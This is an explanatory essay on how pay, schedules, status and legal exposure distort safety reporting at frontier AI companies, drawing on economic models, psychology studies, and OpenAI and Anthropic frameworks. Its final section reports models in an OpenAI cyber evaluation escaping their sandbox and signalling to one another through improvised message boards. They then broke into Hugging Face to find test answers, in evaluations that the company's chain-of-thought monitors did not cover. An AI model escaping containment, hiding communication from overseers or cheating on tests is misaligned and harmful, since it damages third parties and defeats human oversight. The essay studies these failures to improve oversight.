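# How incentives distort safety reporting in AI companies

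## What is a safety signal, and how can it be distorted?

Safety reporting in an AI company means passing information about danger from the people who come across it to the people who can act on it. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their engineers and testers learn things about a new model that nobody outside the company can yet know, and managers rely on their reports to decide whether to test further, add protections, delay a launch or go ahead. But the engineers and testers are paid by a business that earns money by releasing models, and this can affect what they look for, write down and report.

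A safety signal is any information from inside an organisation that bears on whether a system is safe, such as a test result, an incident report, a remark in a meeting or an odd log file. Most signals in AI companies are concerns, exploits or capability findings. A concern is a person's judgement that something may be dangerous, with or without proof. An exploit is a working way to make a system break its rules or to get past its security, such as a prompt that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. A capability finding is evidence that a model can or cannot do something, especially something dangerous.

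One episode can yield all of these. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for tests, and had broken into at least one other company's systems. The models escaped through an exploit, and their ability to find it was a capability finding. Any earlier doubt about the sandbox would have been a concern. If the models had escaped without affecting any other system, the escape would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

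In an invented example, a tester gives a new model better hacking tools than the company's standard tests use, eight days before launch. The tester's only instruction is to break into a practice network that security specialists have hardened against attack. Without guidance, the model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts. The standard tests, finished a week earlier, had found nothing similar.

### Why the finding has consequences

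The tester's result matters because the company has a safety framework, a published set of rules on which findings require which safeguards. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Models need adequate safeguards before release if they reach High, and during development as well if they reach Critical. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. If the invented company has a similar rule, 3 successes in 20 could force it to halt the model's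 development as well as delay the launch.

Such findings do sometimes lead to action. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then unreleased. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) reports delays to parts of the model's development and release. This account comes from OpenAI itself, and one example does not show how many other findings were never acted on.

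How strictly a threshold binds a company also depends on which version of its rules is in force. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is also rewriting its 2025 framework.

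### From the tester to the regulator

The tester decides what to record, whether to run more attempts and whom to tell. Her team lead decides whether the result is solid enough to go further, whether she gets more time and computing power, and how to word the result in the summary. These are small decisions, and no framework describes them in much detail.

The rules become explicit above the team lead. At OpenAI, test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, for example by outside experts. The group can only make recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release. That person may accept whatever risk remains and may decide without the group's participation.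 Company leaders also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms. A committee of the board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Not For Private Gain interprets the committee's powers as an effective right to halt a release. But the board has to learn of a finding before it can use these powers.

Anthropic arranges the upper levels differently. Internal experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, receive the report after that decision. They must also give their approval when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. Anthropic also promises to show the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees. In the invented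 case, that would give the tester, or someone near her, a chance to notice that the 3 successes were missing. But Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so a finding eight days before launch may have to go in another document. The policy requires a separate published analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to report critical safety incidents outside the company, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days from discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a legislative analysis by the California State Assembly. Reportable incidents include a catastrophic risk that has materialized and a loss of control that causes death or injury. A model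 that breaks into a practice network because a tester told it to has probably caused neither.

The finding might reach the state through a second channel. The law, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires large developers to submit confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the regulator would be reading a summary of a summary. The regulator can pass incident reports on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it does not approve launches.

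The tester can also bypass the usual reporting chain. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone with power to act, inside or outside the organisation. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, SB 53 forbids developers to adopt rules that stop covered employees from disclosing activities they reasonably believe endanger public health or safety. Whether to extend such protection to contractors is a harder question, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) weighs the added accountability against the burden of extra reporting channels. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working within a developer report first to a senior safety employee, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. It notes that the channels outside the company are hard to set up while such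 assessments remain voluntary.

### Four distortions

Too little testing can keep a safety signal from appearing at all. The tester got her result through elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. Suppose the model's true chance of success is 15% per attempt and attempts are independent. If her lead had allowed 5 attempts instead of 20, the chance that all of them failed would have been 0.85 to the fifth power, or about 44%. In that case, the lead could have truthfully reported that the model never got in. This kind of distortion, not looking, is hard to catch because no document contradicts the clean result. On paper, OpenAI guards against it by treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

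*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further and calls self-evaluation by developers "structurally incapable of ensuring safety" because commercial incentives and pressure to deploy create blind spots. For example, it says internal red teams, the staff who attack their own company's systems to find faults, are mostly adult technical professionals, who test for the failures they can imagine. The paper argues that blind spots are likely but doesn't count missed dangers, and the Astra case, in which OpenAI's own evaluations raised the alarm, weighs against the strongest form of its argument. Neither point refutes the more modest claim that teams under deadline have little reason to search in unfamiliar places.

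Non-reporting happens after someone has seen the danger. The tester may decide that the 3 successes were a fluke and close the file. Or she may mention them to her lead over lunch, and he suggests writing them up properly after the launch. A report that arrives on the ninth day is too late to inform the release decision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier sociotechnical disasters, lists cultures of "no bad news", active concealment of risk and relentless rush work among the familiar factors.

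People soften a finding when they pass it on but make it sound less serious. The tester writes that the model broke into a hardened network unaided on 3 of 20 attempts. Her lead's summary has "occasional success with non-standard tools". The paper for the review group mentions some improvement on cyber tasks, and the slide for the executives has a green box marked "no blockers". Each author could defend their change to the previous version. Softening can also build up from one model to the next, as people gradually come to accept a warning sign as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance. If the two previous models each broke into the network once and their launches went ahead without incident, the new model's 3 successes look normal too.

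Exaggeration is the opposite distortion. The tester, or a lead who wants a bigger team, writes that the model can breach corporate networks at will, and omits the 17 failures and the fact that nobody was defending the practice network. The company may also find the exaggeration useful, since a dangerous model is also an impressive one. Exaggeration is harmful too, because it can send reviewers after the wrong problem in the last week before launch and gives them a reason to discount the team's next report.

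### How bad news thins out on the way up

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that incentives to perform and to report good news operate at every level of management, so negative information is lost at each level. Senior managers may therefore receive only a small fraction of the information relevant to their decisions, and may systematically underestimate the risk. This can happen without anyone concealing anything. As an illustration, if each of the four handovers between the tester and the board preserved 80% of a warning's force, 41% would reach the board; if each preserved 60%, 13% would. Campos and colleagues present this loss as a principle of risk management and do not measure it in any AI company.

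Some loss of detail is unavoidable and even useful, because a chief executive cannot read every test log and a lead who passed on everything would bury the finding. Summarising becomes distortion when what gets left out depends on how welcome it is. Campos and colleagues therefore want some people whose jobs do not depend on good news: a chief risk officer who does not make the risk decisions, and internal auditors who report to a committee of the board. They also call for a culture in which employees speak up without fear, which they compare to aviation's just culture. Strictly, a just culture is a rule that people can report honest mistakes without punishment but are still penalised for recklessness and deliberate violations. Campos and colleagues borrow much of their scheme from aviation and nuclear power, which are high-reliability industries, meaning that they run hazardous systems with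 very few accidents.

A written promise is the easiest part of a speak-up culture to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 90% for its speak-up culture based on its commitments to anonymous reporting and non-retaliation. The score rates the policy, so an employee's experience of using it could be better or worse.

### Disagreement, and warnings that lose

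Two competent people can disagree about the same 20 attempts without distorting the result, as long as both readings reach the review group with the data attached. One security specialist thinks the practice network is less well defended than any bank's, so the model has not beaten a "hardened" target in the framework's sense. Another points out that real attackers can try again, and at a 15% success rate, ten independent attempts have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The small sample leaves more room for disagreement, since 3 successes in 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. OpenAI acknowledges that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes "holistic judgment".

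A company can decide in advance who must prove their case when a result is in doubt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule that out. Under that practice, the first specialist has to show, not just suspect, that the network was too soft. If the lead dismisses 3 successes as noise when they threaten the launch, a rough check on his motive is to ask whether he would also dismiss 3 unexpected successes on a task that customers would pay for.

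The warning may also reach the chief executive intact and be overruled. Suppose she reads the full result and the review group's advice to delay, questions the tester, and records her reasons for launching on the planned day with the hacking tools switched off and access limited to vetted users. The tester may still think, perhaps rightly, that the decision was wrong, but the fault would lie in the chief executive's judgement and not in the reporting. This launch and the one with the green box look alike from outside because both models come out on schedule. Outsiders would need a record of what each person knew and when to tell them apart.

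### Pay, schedule, status and legal exposure

Four incentives could push a report away from the evidence. The most obvious is pay, since salaries, bonuses and shares may depend on launches or the company's growth, and the tester's lead may have a good deal of all three. Schedule pressure affects even people with no money at stake, because each extra day of testing is a delay that can be traced to a particular person. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most risk work before the final training run, partly to avoid the pressure of release deadlines. That would help with planning safeguards, but it could not have produced this finding, which required the finished model.

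Concern for status can lead people to soften a finding or to exaggerate it. Someone who holds up a launch over 3 successes in 20 may be less likely to be invited onto the next project, while discovering the most dangerous ability of the year may earn them a conference talk.

Legal exposure can also both discourage and encourage reporting. A written finding can become evidence against the company after an accident, which gives managers a reason to discuss problems by phone rather than in a memo. But failing to report can bring civil penalties under SB 53, which the state's attorney general enforces. According to the bill digest on Plural Policy, the law also exempts incident reports, risk assessments and covered employees' reports from the state's public records act, so a developer can report to the state without disclosing the information to competitors and the press.

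## Why do honest people soften or withhold bad news?

A person can soften a warning without lying, by choosing the milder of two accurate words or by waiting for a better moment. Economists usually explain this as a sensible response to how the listener will react or to what the company rewards. Psychologists have found that people also hesitate to pass on bad news even when they have almost nothing to lose.

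### What a board can learn from silence

Handovers can stop a warning as well as weaken it. Suppose a warning has to get through five stages to reach the board, and the person at each stage passes it on with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Only about 33% of warnings (0.8^5) would reach the board, even though each person passes on most of those they receive.

The board must then decide what to make of hearing nothing. Call p the chance that the model has a serious flaw, before anyone reports anything, and r the chance that a warning reaches the board if the flaw exists. Assume that nobody raises false alarms. The board hears nothing if there is no flaw, which has probability 1 − p, or if there is a flaw and the warning gets lost, which has probability p(1 − r). The chance of a flaw given silence is therefore

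p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw (p = 0.1) and the board hears about 33 of them (r = 0.33). Of the 967 models it hears nothing about, 67 are flawed, so hearing nothing about a model should lower the board's estimate of the chance that it is flawed only from 10% to about 7%. A board that assumes r is 0.9 will put that chance at 1.1%, about a sixth of the actual figure.

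This mistake is easy to make because board members see only the last stage. To get 90% of warnings through five stages, each stage would have to pass on about 98% of the warnings it receives. The rate r also covers flaws that nobody looked for. If the company's tests miss half of all serious flaws, r halves even if nobody softens a report.

The weakest assumption here is independence. If four warnings in five are so clear that everyone forwards them, and the team lead never forwards the fifth, then 80% reach the board, not 33%. A company has to measure its own r to know it, as hospital researchers have tried to do by comparing incident reports with patients' records.

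### Cheap talk

Many warnings do arrive, but they are vague. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how this can happen even when the speaker and the listener both act sensibly. It deals with what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that take no effort to send and that the listener cannot check. A tester's feeling that the sandbox is weak is cheap talk, but a log file is not, because anyone can replay it.

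*Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) works through the standard example for students, and it is easy to adapt to a safety team. A tester knows a model's true risk, m, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Her lead doesn't know m but has to choose a risk rating, y. He wants the rating to match the true risk, so his loss is (y − m)². She wants it to be 0.1 lower than the true risk, perhaps because a high rating means weeks of extra work, so her loss is (y − m + 0.1)². Each knows what the other wants.

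Exact numbers cannot stay reliable in this situation. A tester who had found a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 if the lead took her figures at face value. He would come to expect this and add 0.1 back. She would then have to report 0.4 to get the rating she wanted, he would adjust again, and before long he could learn nothing from her numbers.

Rough categories can survive. Let the tester say "low" when the risk is below some cut-off x and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low", the lead picks the middle of the range from 0 to x, which is x/2. On hearing "high", he picks (1 + x)/2. The tester will use the words honestly only if, at the cut-off itself, she does not care which one she says. Her preferred rating there, x − 0.1, must lie exactly halfway between his two responses:

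x − 0.1 = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 0.7.

So "low" leads to a rating of 0.35 and "high" to a rating of 0.85. If the true risk is 0.65, she wants a rating of 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so she says "low". If it is 0.75, she wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so she says "high". She has no reason to misuse either word. But when a speaker leans towards reassurance, the reassuring word is less informative. Here, "low" covers every risk from 0 to 0.69, while "high" covers a much narrower range.

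A third category would not work at this level of disagreement. If b is the gap between the rating the tester wants and the truth, n categories are possible only when 1/n is greater than 2b(n − 1). Here b is 0.1, so three categories would require 0.33 to be greater than 0.4.

| Gap between the tester's wish and the truth | Most categories she can credibly use | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26, 0.49, 0.67, 0.81, 0.91, 0.98 |
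| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none |

At a gap of 0.25 or more, nothing the tester says can change the lead's mind, and he may as well rate every model 0.5. These are also the best cases, because, as Dean points out, another stable outcome always exists in which the speaker talks at random and the listener ignores her. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that such categories exist, but leaves the theorem unchanged.

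The tester also loses from this. With a gap of 0.1 and two categories, her average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the lead could see the truth. She would do better to commit, before she knew any results, to reporting exact figures every time. This is one argument for fixing the format of a safety report before the tests begin.

### When the evidence can speak for itself

A tester who attaches the log file makes a claim that readers can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began the work on verifiable disclosure in 1981, and their result is much more hopeful than those for cheap talk, because it suggests that nobody should be able to hide bad news for long.

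Suppose the teams in a company have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each team can either show its score to the chief executive or keep quiet. If they all kept quiet, she would guess 50 for each, so any team above 50 would gain by showing its score. Once those teams had done so, she would guess 25 for the rest, and the teams above 25 would want to show theirs. This would continue down to zero until every team disclosed, so the chief executive should treat a silent team as having the worst possible score. This is usually called the "unraveling" argument (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Silence is Safest*, 2018).

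A chief executive can be sure that a silent team has a bad result only if she knows that every team has a test score. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studies managers who may or may not have information to disclose. If the chief executive cannot tell whether a team ran the test, a team with a terrible result can stay quiet and pass for one that never tested.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a given team ran the test. The unravelling then stops partway, at the score where the chief executive's guess is the same whether a team shows its result or stays silent. If scores are spread evenly, that score is about 41. Teams with better results show them, teams with worse results stay silent, and the chief executive guesses 41 for every silent team. About 29% of the silent teams are hiding a bad result, and the rest did not run the test. The chief executive knows these proportions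 but cannot tell which team is which. Raising the chance of testing to 90% only lowers the stopping point to about 24.

Skipping a safety test does further harm by making it easier for other teams to hide bad results, because outsiders can't tell whether a team that reports nothing ran the test. A public list of which tests each team has run would solve this, even if it contained no results.

The unravelling argument also assumes a suspicious reader, but real readers are often too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player could reveal or withhold information from another. Players disclosed only favourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld information also predicted accurately, on average, how receivers would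 respond. The trusting receivers resemble the board that assumed r was 0.9. A board that oversees a few launches a year, most of which go well whether or not someone withheld a warning, gets little of the feedback that might make it more sceptical.

### Paying for what can be counted

So far the tester has wanted a lower rating for her own reasons, but a company can also unintentionally steer her away from bad news through what it pays for. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) examined jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the tasks.

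Suppose the tester is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. Her lead asks her to spend 25 of them on standard tests and 15 on open-ended attempts to break the model. Both take the same effort, so she has no reason to object. Then the company introduces a bonus for each standard test she completes. It cannot easily offer one for open-ended work, because a good week of it may turn up nothing. Now every hour she spends on open-ended work costs her part of a bonus. If she cares only about pay and effort, she will stop doing it. She may well work longer hours, but all of them will go into standard tests.

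Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract is a flat wage with no bonus, even for a worker who does not mind a risky income. Their example is a builder whose client can check whether the job finished on time but cannot easily measure courtesy or attention to detail.

Less extreme cases call for a small bonus. Let B₁ be the value to the company of an extra hour of measured work, B₂ the value of an extra hour of unmeasured work, and k the amount of unmeasured work that each extra measured hour displaces. For a worker who does not mind risk, their formula for the best bonus comes down to

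B₁ − kB₂.

If an hour of standard testing is worth $100, an hour of open-ended testing is worth $150, and each hour of standard testing displaces half an hour of open-ended testing, the bonus for standard testing should be $25 an hour. If each hour displaces 0.8 of an hour instead, the bonus should be minus $20, meaning the company should discourage further standard tests. In practice, the value of open-ended testing would be hard to estimate, because a company learns it only when the testing catches a problem or when a problem gets through.

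Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A safety team could pay one tester by results for running the standard test suite and pay a colleague a fixed salary to look for unexpected problems.

In their model the measure stays accurate, and she really ran the tests she counts. But measures can also become inaccurate. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the claim that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating, so the scores no longer showed what the students knew.

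An AI company might tell its teams to have no more than 10 open safety issues on launch day. If a team then goes from 40 open issues to 10 in a month, its engineers may have fixed 30 problems, but they may also have merged several issues into one, relabelled some as product bugs, or stopped filing new ones. Before there was a target, such a drop was fairly good evidence of a safer model, which is why the people who set the target chose that measure.

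### Agreeing with the boss

Companies often let a manager judge each person's work instead of using crude targets. But Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of “Yes Men”*, found that workers whose pay depends on a manager's judgement have a reason to agree with the manager.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism through a boss who has a rough estimate of some number and pays an employee to produce a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, he can judge her only by how close she comes to his estimate. This rewards hard work, because a careful estimate tends to land nearer the truth, and so nearer to his. But if she can guess what he thinks, she can also get closer by moving her answer toward his.

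The invented tester saw a model break into a practice network in 3 of 20 attempts, or 15%. Suppose she knows that her lead expects 5%. If she reports "around 10%, allowing for luck", she halves the gap between her result and his expectation, and she can easily defend the phrase. The lead treats her 10% as independent evidence, although it is partly based on his own opinion, and averages it with his 5% to get 7.5%. If she had reported 15%, he would have reached 10%.

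Safety work is especially prone to this problem because people often can't find out whether a warning was right. If the company delays a launch and fixes the model, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay in order to keep its workers honest. He also expects firms with this problem to make more decisions at the top, presumably because advice from below is less useful.

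Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast’s A Theory of “Yes Men”*, objects that firms run on flattery lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so yes-men are found mainly in government. This is reasonable where bad advice quickly loses a firm money, but less convincing for rare disasters. If a missed warning causes serious harm in one launch out of fifty, a company can ignore warnings through many profitable launches, and a more careful competitor may go bankrupt first.

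A better objection is that some people gain by disagreeing. Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* considers a worker who alone knows how accurate her information is. She may disagree with her boss to show that she is able enough to trust her own evidence. A company can therefore have both yes-men and no-men, and a lead who is told "it's worse than you think" has to consider whether the speaker is reporting evidence or trying to look capable.

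A speaker may also have convinced herself that the bad news is wrong, whereas all of these accounts assume that she knows the truth and softens it. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people whose present happiness depends on what they expect to happen, and who choose how to interpret and remember the signals they receive. A team that has spent two years on a model has a reason to remember the test that found no problems and forget the one with an odd result. Its members could then be sincere in what they report, so asking them to be more honest would not help. Over several launches, this can lead to the normalisation of deviance.

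### Reluctance without a bonus

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people hold back bad news even when nobody pays them to. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes the experiment. Participants, who believed they had come to compare deodorants, overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once because there was very good news for him or, in the other version, very bad news. When Lester walked in, nine of the participants with good news gave him the full message straight away, but only two of those with bad news did. The others with bad news were more likely to tell him to call home without saying what kind of news it was, which was accurate but left out the important part. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

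The numbers are small, but later studies have found the same hesitation. In *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008), 165 people took part in an experiment where one person gave another a score on a fake test. Those giving the scores took longer to begin when the score was low, with no clear difference between telling a close friend and telling a stranger. In another experiment, with 114 people, delays were shortest for high scores, longer for middling ones and longest for low ones, so some of the gap may come from eagerness to share good news.

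Dibble also reviewed videotapes of the first experiment and noticed that people questioned the test's validity only when the score was low, though the test was just as fake when the score was high. A team lead who doubts the practice network only after a bad result is doing the same thing.

Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to deliver test results, some of them in view of the recipient through a two-way mirror. According to The Decision Lab, only participants who thought the recipient could see them were slower to deliver bad results, which suggests that the delay came more from a wish to look caring than from private discomfort. *It’s More Than Self-Presentation* reports a later experiment in which 309 people communicated face to face, by text message or by email. They were about equally reluctant to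 give bad news in each channel, and the results better fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient.

The reason people soften or withhold bad news affects what a company should do. An anonymous form ought to help a lot if they mainly dread being seen as the person who delivered the news, but less if they dread hurting a colleague by delaying a project, because they would still know whose project it is.

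The effect is not universal either. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, experimenters "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People who found the cards forwarded good news more often than bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

### What employees say they keep to themselves

Laboratory studies leave out the employee's relationship with a boss. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, all recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large city university. Thirty-four of them (85%) remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking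 up.

People gave several reasons each:

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 who gave it |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or junior position | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
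| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |
| Poor relationship with the supervisor | 20% |

Formal punishment ranks quite low on this list. More people worried about their reputation with co-workers, which Milliken and colleagues think is because so much work depends on favours and goodwill. Someone known as a complainer is told less and gets less help, and then does the job worse, which seems to confirm the reputation. A policy that forbids managers to fire a tester for reporting bad news can't make her co-workers keep sharing information with her or helping her.

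Some of the things people kept quiet about were similar to safety signals. About a third mentioned not raising problems with how the organisation worked or performed. A man at a not-for-profit organisation told the interviewers, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

Of the 34 people who described keeping quiet about a problem, 26 believed that colleagues also knew about it and were uncomfortable raising it. Morrison and Milliken had earlier called this organisational silence, in which employees learn from one another that speaking up is dangerous or pointless and come to believe the same about issues that nobody has tried to raise. This shared belief also weakens the filtering calculation's assumption that each person decides independently whether to pass on a warning. If five people have all learned the same lesson and one of them would drop a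 warning, the others probably would too.

The sample is small, fairly young and made up of people who volunteered to talk about speaking up, so the 85% figure can't be applied to workers in general, let alone AI researchers. The interviewees also relied on memory, and the question covered anything from unequal pay to an incompetent colleague. Larger studies support some of the findings. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of them among healthcare workers, in which feeling powerless contributed to silence. The Decision Lab summarises a 1986 survey of more than 300 employees across eight ranks at a public utility. Employees who trusted their supervisors and found them supportive reported distorting information less when they passed it upward, while those with unclear roles reported distorting it more.

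### Conscience and professional pride

The economic models mostly leave out the possibility that the tester wants to tell the truth. In the cheap-talk model, she feels no guilt when she calls a risk of 0.69 "low". Guilt about misleading her lead would have much the same effect as narrowing the gap between what the two of them want. Halving that gap from 0.1 to 0.05 would give her three credible categories instead of two.

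Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for workers who enjoy their work up to a point, so a flat wage can still get some work done in their model. But they leave out a tester who likes breaking AI models more than running standard tests. She would give up some bonus to keep doing it, and the company would lose less of her open-ended work than the calculation predicts. Many people go into safety work for reasons like this, so the incentive models probably overstate the damage when the stakes are small. It is harder to guess how much people's pride in their work would offset the incentive of a large share grant.

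Some people do speak up even when it harms them. Milliken and colleagues mention Sherron Watkins of the energy company Enron, Cynthia Cooper of the telecoms company WorldCom and Coleen Rowley of the FBI, who all took problems to their bosses. Six of the 40 people they interviewed could not remember ever feeling unable to raise a concern.

But conscience does not always lead people to give a warning. One interviewee in five stayed silent partly to protect somebody else, such as a boss she liked or a predecessor about to retire. Pride can also keep people quiet, since a tester who built the standard tests may be slow to accept that those tests missed something. Even people who feel a duty to speak may be too afraid to do it. A man at a financial services firm watched his company push out a co-worker without explanation. He had a good relationship with the bosses and felt "a moral imperative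 to act", but he did nothing because he was afraid of losing his job or their favour.

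## What happens to warnings when a launch date is set?

Two OpenAI employees told top executives in writing that they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, in July 2026, models under test broke out of OpenAI's sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

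The reporters saw the two employees' emails, so there is little doubt that the employees gave the warning. The evidence for what followed is weaker. In the reprint by Business Standard (2026), the claim that OpenAI added no security protocols comes from the workers themselves, who were not permitted to speak publicly about sensitive matters. Outside security researchers also told the reporters that OpenAI at first disregarded bugs they had found, including some that exposed employees' internal communications.

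According to an automated summary attached to one reprint of The New York Times article, OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and prompt action on reported issues. The company answered at more length in November, after Reuters spoke to five people who described years of internal complaints about security. In AsiaOne's reprint of the Reuters report, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), spokesperson Elana Widmann says that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively".

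Most of the complaints in the Reuters report were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, a different problem from models getting out. But the five people gave a similar explanation for why little changed. Some staff had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board, and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, offered a general opinion of the industry, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

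### Four chances to notice

There was another warning besides the emails. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the model's full ability. The agents (models that act on their own through software tools) had no direct internet access, but they got out through Artifactory, an internal store from which they could fetch software packages. OpenAI's August technical report shows what staff noticed and when.

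| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent leaving messages for other agents in Artifactory, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response still did not know about the messages in early July |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
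| July 5 | An unauthorised user and other signs of a break-in, after Artifactory crashed | Staff took Artifactory offline, closed the known holes and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

On July 8, a day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again by a new route. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, looking for answers to their test questions. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data.

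The responders on June 27 had already worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but eight days later the people leading the response to the crash did not know this. They removed shared passwords and blocked the routes they knew about. That would be a sensible response to an ordinary break-in, but it did not address the agents' habit of helping one another. By the evening of July 8, the agents had a new message board, written in folder names.

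OpenAI's account contains no sign that anyone softened a report or mentioned a deadline, although this looks like the loss of information between handovers. The on-call staff may have had no rule for the situation. A test in which models are supposed to hack things will produce alerts about hacking, so someone who saw one on a Saturday could reasonably conclude that the test was working. OpenAI has since begun writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

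The delay may also have changed the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI trained it while the first message board and the unintended internet access were still available, and believes this training reinforced the habit of communicating through improvised channels. If someone had acted on the late-May observation, the company might have had a model less prone to this behavior in July, as well as a better sandbox.

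Two OpenAI documents from August 26 describe the company's failure slightly differently. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report more bluntly, saying that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

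### Would more monitoring have prevented the attack?

OpenAI's account supports the two employees on one important point. The company already had chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. They covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

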